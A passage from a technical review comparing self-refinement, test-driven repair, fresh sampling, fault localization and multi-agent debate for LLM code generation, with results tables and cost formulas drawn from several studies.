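Self-Debug adds that information by running the code. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which each turn has up to three steps. The model writes a program, explains it, and receives a feedback message. The message may state only whether the program is right or wrong, or include the failed test and the program's actual output. The model can also describe line by line what the program would do on an input, without running it, which the paper calls a trace. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the program is correct or after ten turns, though most successful repairs took no more than three.

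Chen, Lin and colleagues ran the loop on the 500 test exercises in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise had three tests, and the model saw one of them. They ran the loop with and without executing that test, which separates the value of the test result from the value of reflection. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved.

| Set-up | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
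| One attempt | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| Right-or-wrong message, no test run | 57.6 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| Right-or-wrong message, test run | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| Trace, no test run | 66.2 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| Trace and test result, test run | 70.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 |

In the second and third rows, the message contains no details of the error. The rows differ in whether the model has to judge the program unaided or can rely on a test result. Having the test result turned a loss of 3.8 points into a gain of 6.8 for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Much of the benefit of running a test may therefore come from knowing which programs to leave unchanged. Reflection without a test also helped in some cases, raising GPT-4's score by more than three points and, with a trace, Codex's by almost five.

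These gains may not carry over fully to contests, partly because the visible test was also one of the three that decided the score. More than a tenth of the initial programs could also be fixed by changing the order or type of a function's arguments, a mistake that is less likely in a contest program that reads its input in a specified format.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares Self-Refine and Self-Debug across all 21 combinations of seven models and three Python benchmarks. For each model and problem, both methods revised the same first program once, so neither could do better just by starting from a better draft.

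| Effect on correctness | Self-Refine | Self-Debug |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations where it rose | 4 | 16 |
| Combinations with no change | 1 | 5 |
| Combinations where it fell | 16 | 0 |
| Largest change, in percentage points | −8.07 | +9.57 |

The study also counted how many programs each method fixed and broke. Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed. Running the code helped only when the model responded to the failure with an effective change. The 21 combinations are not independent experiments because they share models and benchmarks, but a split this lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance.

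Self-Refine used more additional tokens than Self-Debug, so a shortage of computation cannot explain why it did worse. For most of these combinations, it would have been better not to run Self-Refine at all. Self-Debug improved results more per extra token, though its value for money depended on each model's prices and was lower when the first program was usually correct already.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* ran multiple rounds on LiveCodeBench, which could have repaired damage from the first, but found no reliable improvement in pass@1 and often a decline. Critics reported flaws in correct programs, and the solver introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Qiu and Gill's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is at the better end of this range, with the model scoring 77% both with the loop and with a single attempt. This tie means that the loop fixed as many programs as it broke, possibly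 none.

### Does the critic share the solver's errors?

One proposed cause is that the solver and the critic have the same weights. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program is likely to misread it again when reviewing, and so to approve the program.

This idea draws on earlier work outside programming. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept its first mathematics answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

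Some earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. This sets b to zero, since the loop never changes a correct answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% in the same experiment. Other gains came from critique prompts that contained requirements missing from the first prompt. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, a model had to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, and Self-Refine raised coverage of the list from 44% to 67%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues told the model at the outset to include all of the concepts, it covered 81.8% on the first attempt, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%. In a fair test on contest problems, the solver's prompt would likewise mention time limits and unusual inputs if the critic's prompt does.

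Shared errors explain why a critic approves wrong programs, which keeps f low, but not why it rejects correct ones, which raises b. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) suggests that the false alarms may arise because assistants tend to accept the premise of a request, so a model asked to find and fix a defect may report one that isn't there. A different critic might catch errors that the solver misses, and a prompt that allows for the program being correct might reduce false alarms. Huang, Chen and colleagues tried such a neutral prompt with GPT-4-Turbo on school mathematics, and accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds.

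A different model is not necessarily a better critic. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, smaller critics made the regressions worse and raised the total cost because they triggered more rounds. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested small models in loops that ran the code. With one 3-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles, the loop raised the number of HumanEval exercises solved from 76.6 to 94.0 out of 164, averaged over five runs. Using a Qwen model in one of the roles gave 93.6, so a second model added no measurable benefit when the feedback came from running the code.

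### Why a loop with tests is a different method

The case against self-criticism does not apply to loops that run tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues made this exception themselves, and two of them, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, had also worked on Self-Debug. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* likewise finds that self-correction can work with reliable external feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a failing test as an executable counterexample, which shows that the program is wrong on a particular input even if the model rates it as correct. Gains from Self-Debug therefore cannot be used as evidence for Self-Refine, or losses from Self-Refine as evidence against repair in general.

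Tests help in the fix-and-break formula mainly by lowering b. If the loop revises only programs that fail a public test, and the test is sound, it leaves every correct program alone. Any repair is then a net gain. However, it also ignores wrong programs that pass. Let v be the share of wrong programs that fail a public test, and g the share of those that the loop fixes. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A + (1-A)\,v\,g$$

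Program D from the voting example passes its public test, so this loop would never repair it. The *GRAPHAHA* results imply that about 41% of the wrong programs in that experiment had also passed every public test and so would not have been repaired.

The model can write more tests to catch them, but these may be wrong too. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% on MBPP for the tests that Reflexion, another repair method, generates for itself, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes. Conversely, a test with the wrong expected output makes a correct program fail and exposes it to an unnecessary rewrite, so b is no longer zero.

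Even with sound feedback, repairs tend to succeed early and on problems that the model could already solve. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed came from the first revision. The models began with five independent samples per problem, and a failing program was 36 times as likely to be repaired when at least one of the other four had passed as when all five had failed. Many successful repairs were therefore on problems where another independent sample would also have had a fair chance of passing.

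## At the same cost, is it better to repair a program or write a new one?

When a program fails a test, the model can repair it or write a new one from the problem statement. Self-Debug and similar repair loops improve on a single attempt, but writing new programs with the same number of tokens might have helped as much. The better choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed, how many tokens it uses, and which tests are available to the model.

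### When a repair is worth its tokens

Let r be the probability that a repair of the failed program is correct, and s the probability that a fresh sample on the same problem is correct. If the two attempts cost $c_r$ and $c_s$ tokens, repair is the better next step when

$$\frac{r}{c_r} > \frac{s}{c_s}$$

The chances that a repair and a new program will succeed should both be calculated given that the first program failed. Suppose that half of all problems are easy and the model solves them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it solves them 10% of the time. Its first program is correct on 50% of problems overall. But 90% of its failures are on hard problems, so after a failure, a new program succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

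Assume, as in the earlier worked example, that a program takes 1,000 tokens to write and a critique takes 400. A repair then uses 1,400 tokens and has to succeed more than 25% of the time to beat a fresh sample. If tokens read also count, a fresh sample uses 1,500 tokens and a repair uses 2,900, because the model also reads the failed program. The repair then has to succeed about 35% of the time.

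After a second sample fails, the problem is more likely to be hard. The chance that the next new sample is correct drops to 11%, so a repair needs only a 15% chance of success to be as good a choice, counting only the tokens the model writes. Repair can therefore become the better choice after several samples have failed, unless its own chance of success has fallen just as far. It often does fall, because a model that rarely solves a problem also rarely repairs its own programs for it.

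This rule accounts only for the next step. A failed repair may still leave the program closer to a correct one, and the next repair can build on it.

### Repair trees

Olausson and colleagues set up the comparison that later studies have followed. Their repair tree branches from the problem statement into $n_p$ independent programs. If none passes the tests, the model reads each program's error message and writes $n_{fr}$ repairs for that program, each with an explanation of what went wrong. The tree then contains $n_p + n_p n_{fr}$ programs, and the baseline is the same number of independent samples. Either method solves a problem if any of its programs passes every test.

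The experiment used 300 APPS problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, for a total of 20, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 independent samples. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, for a total of 22, it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent samples. GPT-4's best setting gained 8% over its baseline. This gain is relative, so a baseline of 50% would rise to 54%.

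The number of initial programs mattered more than the number of repairs. If there are only two initial programs and both are based on a misreading of the problem, twenty repairs may all start from the same error. Ten initial programs are more likely to include one that needs only a small correction.

GPT-3.5 gained little from repair over the full set but up to 34% on competition-level problems. There were only 60 competition-level problems, and 1.5% of its repairs on them passed, so the gain probably amounts to few additional problems solved. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and 8.6% on competition-level ones. Repair also looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time, as a person using a chat assistant might, instead of writing all its first programs before repairing any.

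Poor diagnosis of errors limited the repairs. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, then had GPT-4 write repairs from those explanations. These repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. On competition-level problems, the success rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%, though these were only three of the study's 20 problems. The researchers judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human explanations. The comparison shows how much repair could improve with better diagnosis, but it does not count the participants' time.

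A fixed tree gives every failed program the same number of repairs, although some are more promising than others. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a small model to choose which repair to try next. The repair model first proposes several edits in words, without writing the programs. For each edit, the small model predicts F(m), the probability that the edit leads to a correct program within m revisions. If at most b revisions remain along that branch, the edit's priority is

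$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{m=1}^{b} F(m)$$

For example, suppose three revisions remain. One edit has a 40% chance of fixing the program immediately and no chance of leading to a fix later, so its priority is 0.40. Another has a 10% chance of leading to a fix within one revision, 30% within two and 70% within three, so its priority is 0.37. The system tries the 40% edit first, even though the other is more likely to lead to a fix within three revisions.

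On contest-style problems that the small model had not seen, this method, CodeTriage, needed 11.5 revisions on average to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best earlier method and 16.5 for choosing at random. It generated 12% fewer tokens than the alternative that used the fewest. Every problem in that test had a fix that the search could reach. With eleven other repair models and no guarantee of a reachable fix, the advantage was small. After 16 revisions, CodeTriage had solved 84.8% of problems and the best earlier method 83.8%. Each search began from one failed program and could not write a new one from scratch, so the results show how to use tokens for repair, but not whether repair is better than sampling new programs.

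### What a failed program does to the next attempt

Unlike a fresh prompt, a repair prompt contains the failed program and information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separates the effects of these two additions with a placebo prompt, which shows the model its failed program but says only that it was incorrect. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python exercises and stopped at the first success. The table shows the share solved and, in brackets, the total tokens written.

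| Model size | Fresh sample | Failed program only | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% (63,000) | 68.8% (90,000) | 68.8% (129,000) | 68.8% (345,000) |
| 3 billion | 77.8% (76,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 74.3% (284,000) |
| 7 billion | 82.0% (49,000) | 80.2% (59,000) | 81.0% (55,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

For the two smaller models, fresh samples solved more exercises and used fewer tokens than any form of repair. At 7 billion parameters, the differences in accuracy were too small to be reliable, but fresh samples still used the fewest tokens. Repair with test output gained 12.2 points over no retry for the smallest model, so it would have looked like a clear success if fresh samples had not been tested.

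Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its earlier program tends to write it again. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Other code did not have this effect, as accuracy hardly changed when Verma added two solved exercises to the prompt instead of the failed program.

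Anchoring does less harm when the first program is better. Showing the failed program to a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the exercises on its first attempt lowered its score by 13.8 points. The drop was 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 71%. This pattern comes from six configurations of small models and may not extend to much stronger ones.

Verma found no reliable benefit from the test output itself, but *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) did. İşcan tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier samples had all failed the public tests. Each method then had four more attempts, and a successful program had to pass hidden tests as well. Fresh sampling solved 26 cases, as did repair given the failed program and facts from running it. Repair given only the failed program solved 8. When generic text in the same layout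 replaced the facts, repair solved 15 fewer cases. The facts therefore offset the harm from showing the failed program, but gave repair no advantage over fresh sampling.

### Editing only the suspicious lines

A full repair rewrites the whole program, which costs at least as much as a fresh sample. Changing one or two lines is far cheaper, if the system can find the right ones. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters, and later a fourth of 24 billion. The system runs the program on its tests and gives each line ℓ a suspicion score:

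$$\frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,[n_f(\ell)+n_p(\ell)]}}$$

$N_f$ is the number of failing tests, and $n_f(\ell)$ and $n_p(\ell)$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute line $\ell$. With two failing and three passing tests, a line scores 0.82 if both failing tests and one passing test execute it, and 0.63 if all five tests execute it. The system removes the block of lines with the highest score and has the model fill the gap.

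This can fail in two ways for program D from the voting example, which has a bug on negative numbers. D passes the public test, so there is no failure to trace. Even with a failing test, if D is a simple loop without branches, every test executes every line, so all the scores are equal.

Both problems were common. Of 488 failed programs from the first three models, 212 passed every public test, and the public tests identified a usable block of lines in only 44. A much larger set of tests, which a contestant would not have, identified a usable block in 177 programs.

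Jha compared three approaches on those 177 programs, with 16 tries of each. Fresh samples were correct 10.1% of the time, edits to the suspicious lines 4.4%, and edits of the same size at random places 1.1%. Targeting the suspicious lines may have helped, but the difference from random edits was not statistically clear for any single model. Fresh samples did clearly better than targeted edits for both Qwen models and the later Mistral model, but there was no clear difference for Gemma.

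Each targeted edit took 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh program. Per token, a single edit was about seven times as likely to succeed, so the rule at the start of this section would favour it. But repeated edits rarely gave the model another chance to succeed, because 49% of them put back exactly the text that the system had removed. Sixteen edits used about as many tokens as one fresh sample and repaired 6.8% of the programs, whereas one fresh sample succeeded 10.1% of the time and sixteen succeeded 27.8% of the time. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to lower r after each failed repair, just as they lower s after each failed sample.

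Allowing larger edits, with a median of five lines instead of one, did not change the result. However, Jha used the tests only to decide where to edit. The model did not receive a failing input with its expected output, so the experiment provides little evidence about repairs that begin with a diagnosis.

### Repair with stronger models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports better results for repair. Seven models had up to five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval exercises and received the error message after each failure. Repair raised every model's score above its first-attempt score, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five independent samples per exercise and counted an exercise as solved if any sample passed.

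| Model | Repair | Tokens | Five fresh samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |

As in Verma's experiments, the weakest model did better with fresh samples, and stronger models did as well or better with repair. The largest gap in favour of repair was six exercises, and part of it may be because the repairs used no randomness in word choice while the samples used a good deal.

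Arimbur concludes that repair always used tokens more efficiently, but the comparison applied different stopping rules. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the sampling totals cover five samples for every exercise, including those that the first sample solved. The 70-billion-parameter model used 231,000 tokens for 820 samples, or about 280 per sample. In the repair runs, its first attempts solved 136 of the 164 exercises. If a first random sample did equally well, only 28 exercises would need more samples. Sampling with the same stopping rule would then take at most 276 samples, or roughly 78,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. The same estimate favours sampling for all four models, though the unsolved exercises may need longer programs than average.

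Repair success also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies almost exactly what to change. A wrong answer may mean that the whole algorithm is unsuitable, in which case a new sample is more likely than a repair to use a different one.

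Arimbur also tried repair on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, without a sampling baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, while the other three models gained 2 to 8 points. Arimbur partly attributes the initial 0% to the required input and output format. Clearer instructions in the first prompt might have prevented some of those failures.

### Feedback from the tests that decide the score

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for repair. Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard coding tasks, with the same token limit for each method. In their proposer-reviewer loop, the proposer writes a program, the system runs the tests, the reviewer (a separate call) turns the failures into a list of defects, and the proposer revises the program. They compared this loop with independent sampling and a perfect selector, which used the tests to find a correct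 program if there was one. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Token limit per task | Sampling with a perfect selector | Proposer-reviewer loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 86.7% | 100% |

Sampling led at the smallest limit, where the loop had few tokens to split between writing and reviewing. This split can greatly affect the results. In a separate test with 10,000 tokens, the loop solved 93.3% of tasks when it used 80% of its tokens to write programs and 6.7% when it used 10%.

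Li and Shi explain the result at 20,000 tokens by arguing that a failing test adds new information to the prompt, which can lead the model to programs it would otherwise be very unlikely to write. Independent samples, by contrast, all depend on the same model and the same prompt. This is a sound explanation of how repair can beat sampling, but it does not show that sampling had reached a limit. The sampling score rose by almost nine points between the last two budgets, and Li and Shi did not test a larger one.

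The repair loop also used feedback from the same tests that determined its score. Some of the tasks depend on details such as how to order pre-release version numbers, and one failing test, with its expected output, may reveal the rule that the model got wrong. The sampling method used the tests only to check finished programs, so their results could not influence how any sample was written. In a contest, a repair loop could not use feedback from the scoring tests either.

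Many studies of repair share this design. Olausson and colleagues gave their models the full test suite, Verma quoted failures from the tests used for scoring, and the CodeTriage experiments ran every test after each revision. Repair therefore had information that it would lack in a programming contest, and some of its lead may come from that information when it wins. The same advantage makes the result stronger when fresh samples win, as they did for Verma's smaller models.

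Another weakness is that the comparison used only 15 tasks. At 20,000 tokens, the loop solved all 15 and sampling solved 13. A method with a true success rate of 82% would still solve all 15 about one time in twenty. Li and Shi emphasise that the loop reached 100% in all three runs, but each run used the same 15 tasks, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. On 32 further tasks, the loop raised the score from 29 to 32, but Li and Shi report no sampling result for that set.

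One of Li and Shi's control experiments also suggests that test output mainly saved tokens. A reviewer that saw only the code raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13, using about 7,100 tokens per task. One that also saw the test failures raised it from 11 to 14, using about 2,600. Each figure comes from a single run. Their loop keeps the best-scoring version it has produced, so a bad revision could not lower the score even when the reviewer saw no test results.

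### What a contestant could do

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, came closer to contest conditions by using the 165 CodeContests test problems, taking feedback only from the public tests, and scoring the submitted program on all the tests. Each method allowed up to three programs and one submission. In fresh sampling, the model wrote three independent programs, and the public tests determined which one was submitted. In repair, the model wrote one program and revised it up to twice, stopping early if it passed the public tests. The researchers also tried both methods with prompts that made the model reason about the problem before writing code.

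| Percentage of problems solved | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Fresh samples with reasoning | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Repair | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Repair with reasoning | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Without the extra reasoning, repair solved about seven fewer problems than fresh sampling with GPT-4o and about four more with each Llama model. When both methods used reasoning, repair led by about 2.5 percentage points for the first two models and by 8.3 points, or roughly 14 problems, for the largest. In the repair runs, the Llama 3.1 models got the reasoning prompt only after a failure, which may have encouraged them to reconsider their approach instead of adjusting their code.

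This is the best evidence here that repair can help without feedback from the hidden tests. But the comparison matched the number of programs, not tokens. A repair run could stop before its third program if an early one passed, but its prompts had to include the earlier programs and the error messages. Zheng and colleagues also chose their reasoning prompts partly by results on the same test problems, so the scores with reasoning may be slightly too high.

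When Llama 3.1 70B could write 100 programs and submit ten, it did best with repair chains of at most three programs. Beyond that, another independent start helped more than another revision. More detailed feedback did not reliably help. It made successive programs more alike, and most models did best with a simple pass-or-fail message or the failed tests. These results fit both Verma's account of anchoring and Olausson and colleagues' preference for many first programs with one repair each.

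Repair guided by public tests also misses wrong programs that pass all of those tests, which made up 43% of the failed programs in Jha's study. Voting among independent samples can still help with these. A contestant's system could therefore generate several programs, give those that fail a public test one or two rounds of repair, and then vote among all the programs that pass.

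## How does debate between copies of a model work on programs, and when should it stop?

Multi-agent debate challenges a program with other answers to the same problem, whereas a repair loop challenges it with a failing test. Debate could help where a vote fails, because an agent in the minority may have an argument that persuades the others. But it could also persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer.

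### The original protocol

In the debates that Du and colleagues set up, the agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Agents asked to treat the other answers as "additional advice" took longer to agree and gave better final answers than agents asked to respond "based off" the others' opinions. Accuracy on arithmetic stopped improving after about four rounds.

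Debate also clearly beat voting on arithmetic. A single GPT-3.5 agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote among three copies scored 69.0%, and debate among three copies scored 81.8%. Sometimes all the agents began with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote over their first answers cannot do. In other debates, the agents agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently confirmed it.

### What changes when the answer is a program

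Agents cannot tell whether two programs do the same thing as easily as they can tell whether two numbers match. Suppose three agents write programs B, D and E from the earlier voting example, where the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. B is correct. D and E start their best sum at 0, so they fail when every number is negative. If the agents exchange only code, the two that wrote D and E may persuade the one that wrote B that B's starting value of −1,000,000,000 is a mistake.

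The system can also execute the programs and show the agents the outputs. On a list containing only −4, B prints −4 and the other two print 0. A vote would choose 0, but an agent can work out by hand that the only possible run sums to −4, so the minority has evidence that the others can check.

*DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) has two different models debate by testing each other's programs. Each model writes a program and revises it using the sample tests in the problem. It then reads the other's program, looks for a weakness and writes an input meant to expose it. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and each model compares the code and outputs before revising its own program.

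The last step also needs changing. The system can group the final programs by their outputs, as in self-consistency for code, or ask a judge to choose one. With three agents, a vote on outputs can easily end in a three-way tie.

### What consensus stopping saves

A debate with a fixed number of rounds continues even if all the agents agree at the start. Consensus stopping checks for agreement after the first answers and after every round. If the agents agree, the system submits one of their programs. Otherwise, they read one another's programs and revise their own. If they still disagree at the round limit, a vote or a judge decides.

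The system can check whether the agents agree in three ways. It can run their programs on the same inputs and see whether the outputs match, which needs no model calls beyond those that create the inputs. It can have the agents state in their answers whether they agree, although two agents may say they do while their programs behave differently. Or it can have a judge read all the programs and decide, which adds a model call to each check.

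Let N be the number of agents, R the maximum number of debate rounds, and $a_t$ the probability that the agents agree after round t, given that they have not agreed before. Round 0 is the first set of answers. Without a judge, the expected number of calls is

$$N\left[1+\sum_{t=1}^{R}\;\prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-a_s)\right]$$

Each product is the probability that round t takes place. Suppose three agents may debate for up to two rounds, with a 40% chance of agreeing before the debate and, if they don't, a 50% chance of agreeing after one round. The expected number of calls is 3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 5.7, compared with nine for the full debate. With the token counts and prices assumed earlier, the average cost falls from 13.5 cents to 7.9. A judge that reads all three programs at every check, including the last, would add about 2.1 cents.

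As agents are added, token use grows faster than the number of programs, because every agent reads every program. The next table applies the same assumptions to one round of debate. In the last column, one extra call writes a 400-token summary, and each agent reads that summary and its own program instead of all the programs.

| Agents | Tokens written | Tokens read | Tokens read with a summary |
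|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 105,000 | 29,500 |

Du and colleagues used summaries in their larger debates and found that these also improved accuracy. Summarizing programs is riskier because a summary could leave out the one line that matters, such as the line that sets a starting value to 0.

### When the agents agree on a mistake

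Agreement is only useful as a stopping signal if correct programs agree more often than wrong ones. In the earlier case, 30% of a model's programs are correct and 40% share the same mistake. Three independent programs are all correct 2.7% of the time and all make that mistake 6.4% of the time, so about 70% of unanimous first rounds would end the debate with a wrong program. If only 20% of programs shared the mistake, 77% of unanimous first rounds would be right.

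Poor test inputs make false agreement more likely. B, D and E all print 7 on the public test, so a check that used only this test would stop the debate before it began. The system would then submit a wrong program two times out of three.

If the copies agree on a wrong program, more debate won't necessarily fix it. Du and colleagues found it very difficult to get an agent to change its answer about a fact when many copies of the model gave the same answer. A new input on which the programs produce different outputs is more likely to help than another round of debate.

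### Why debate may add nothing to the vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that in a simple model of debate, discussion does not make an agent more likely to be right on average. They represent an agent's belief as weights on a fixed set of possible answers. If the weights add up to S and a share p of them is on the correct answer, the agent gives that answer with probability p. It then reads N answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. If c of the N answers are correct, the new share is

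$$p' = \frac{pS + c}{S+N}$$

When all the agents have the same belief, the expected value of c is Np, so the expected value of p′ is (pS + Np)/(S + N) = p. This makes p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but the movements cancel out on average.

For example, three agents might choose between two answers, each with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, their shared belief in the right answer is 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% or 75%, depending on whether zero, one, two or three of their first answers were right. The average of these beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is still 60%.

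The agents' vote is right 64.8% of the time before the round of debate and 64.2% after it. The debate took six model calls, while a vote among five independent agents would have been right 68.3% of the time using five calls. Voting helps by combining independent answers, but debate makes the agents' errors more alike.

Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions, none about code. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate setting 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Each debate had two rounds after the first answers, so it used 15 calls, while the vote used five. The average accuracy of individual agents barely changed between rounds, which is consistent with the argument.

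Debate scored slightly higher than the vote on some test sets, including medical questions. On arithmetic with Qwen, however, the vote scored 99%, while debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A single agent scored 81%, so debate seems to have made the answers worse there. Du and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic with GPT-3.5, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

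### What could change the result

The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, that the agents each one reads share its belief on average, and that the set of possible answers is fixed. The first assumption is the most doubtful for programs, because an agent that works out the answer for the list −4 has a reason to side with the minority. The third can also fail, because a debate can produce a program that none of the agents wrote at first, by combining one agent's algorithm with another's input handling.

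Accuracy can also fall below what the mathematical model predicts. The model covers an agent that rereads only its own answers, which Choi and colleagues treat as a form of self-refinement. It predicts no change in accuracy on average, but Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 of the 21 combinations of language model and benchmark described earlier.

Even with different models, the group's average belief in the right answer is still not expected to rise if every agent reads every other and their beliefs carry the same total weight. Different models may bring different knowledge, but the debate must also favour the right answer. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11 and the pair solved 17, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

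Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which, once an agent gave the right answer, the system kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires knowing the right answer, so the result shows how much debate could gain from a reliable signal of correctness. As a substitute for that signal, they had agents keep any answer that matched the majority. After two rounds, this version averaged 76.3%, up from 73.3% but just below the plain vote.

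Execution feedback can provide a similar signal for programs. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, however many agents support it. The system can then ask only the agents whose programs fail to revise them, which protects correct programs just as a repair loop that revises only failures does.

### Summarising and translating code

*Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on code summarisation and translation, and the 2026 journal version added two tasks about predicting a program's inputs and outputs. Three agents speak in turn, so the second reads the first's answer and the third reads both. A judge then picks an acceptable answer or rejects them all. The debate has three stages, which for translation are writing the new program, fixing its syntax and fixing its behaviour.

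Debate gave the clearest gains on code summarisation. With CodeLlama-7B on Python code, an automatic measure of how well a summary matches the code rose from 48.4 out of 100 with self-consistency to 90.5 with debate. This measures the quality of a summary, so it is weak evidence of whether debate would produce correct programs.

Translation is closer to programming because tests can check the result. In one direction between Python and Java, single-agent prompting scored zero with both models on all three datasets, which looks more like a formatting failure than an inability to translate. The table shows the percentage of correct translations in the other direction.

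| Model and dataset | Self-consistency, five samples | Debate | Debate with early stopping | Debate with judge feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeNet | 55.3 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, AVATAR | 56.9 | 51.6 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, EvalPlus | 60.8 | 26.2 | 62.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o, CodeNet | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o, AVATAR | 46.2 | 38.4 | 41.8 | 50.8 |
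| GPT-4o, EvalPlus | 65.2 | 25.0 | 40.2 | 47.0 |

Standard debate lost to self-consistency in four of the six comparisons, although it used about twice as many calls per problem (ten rather than five) and more than five times as many tokens. In the version with judge feedback, a stage restarts when the judge rejects every answer, and the system gives the agents feedback on what was wrong. This version beat self-consistency in five of the six comparisons, but used almost five times as many tokens. Chun and colleagues did not test self-consistency with a similar budget.

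Early stopping ends the debate as soon as the judge accepts an answer. It improved on standard debate in ten of twelve comparisons, counting both directions of translation, and used 13% to 17% fewer tokens. The failed debates help explain why, since many of them began with agreement. The judge accepted no answer in 786 debates, 17% of the total across all four tasks. In 59% of these, the agents mostly agreed at first but later disagreed, often because they found new faults in an answer they had shared. The figure was 80% for the failed translation debates.

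Agents moved from disagreement to a bad agreement in only 13% of the failures. That probably understates the problem, because the count leaves out debates where the judge accepted a wrong answer. Early stopping can also end a useful disagreement. On input prediction, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 56.4% to 46.8%.

### Debating only when confidence is low

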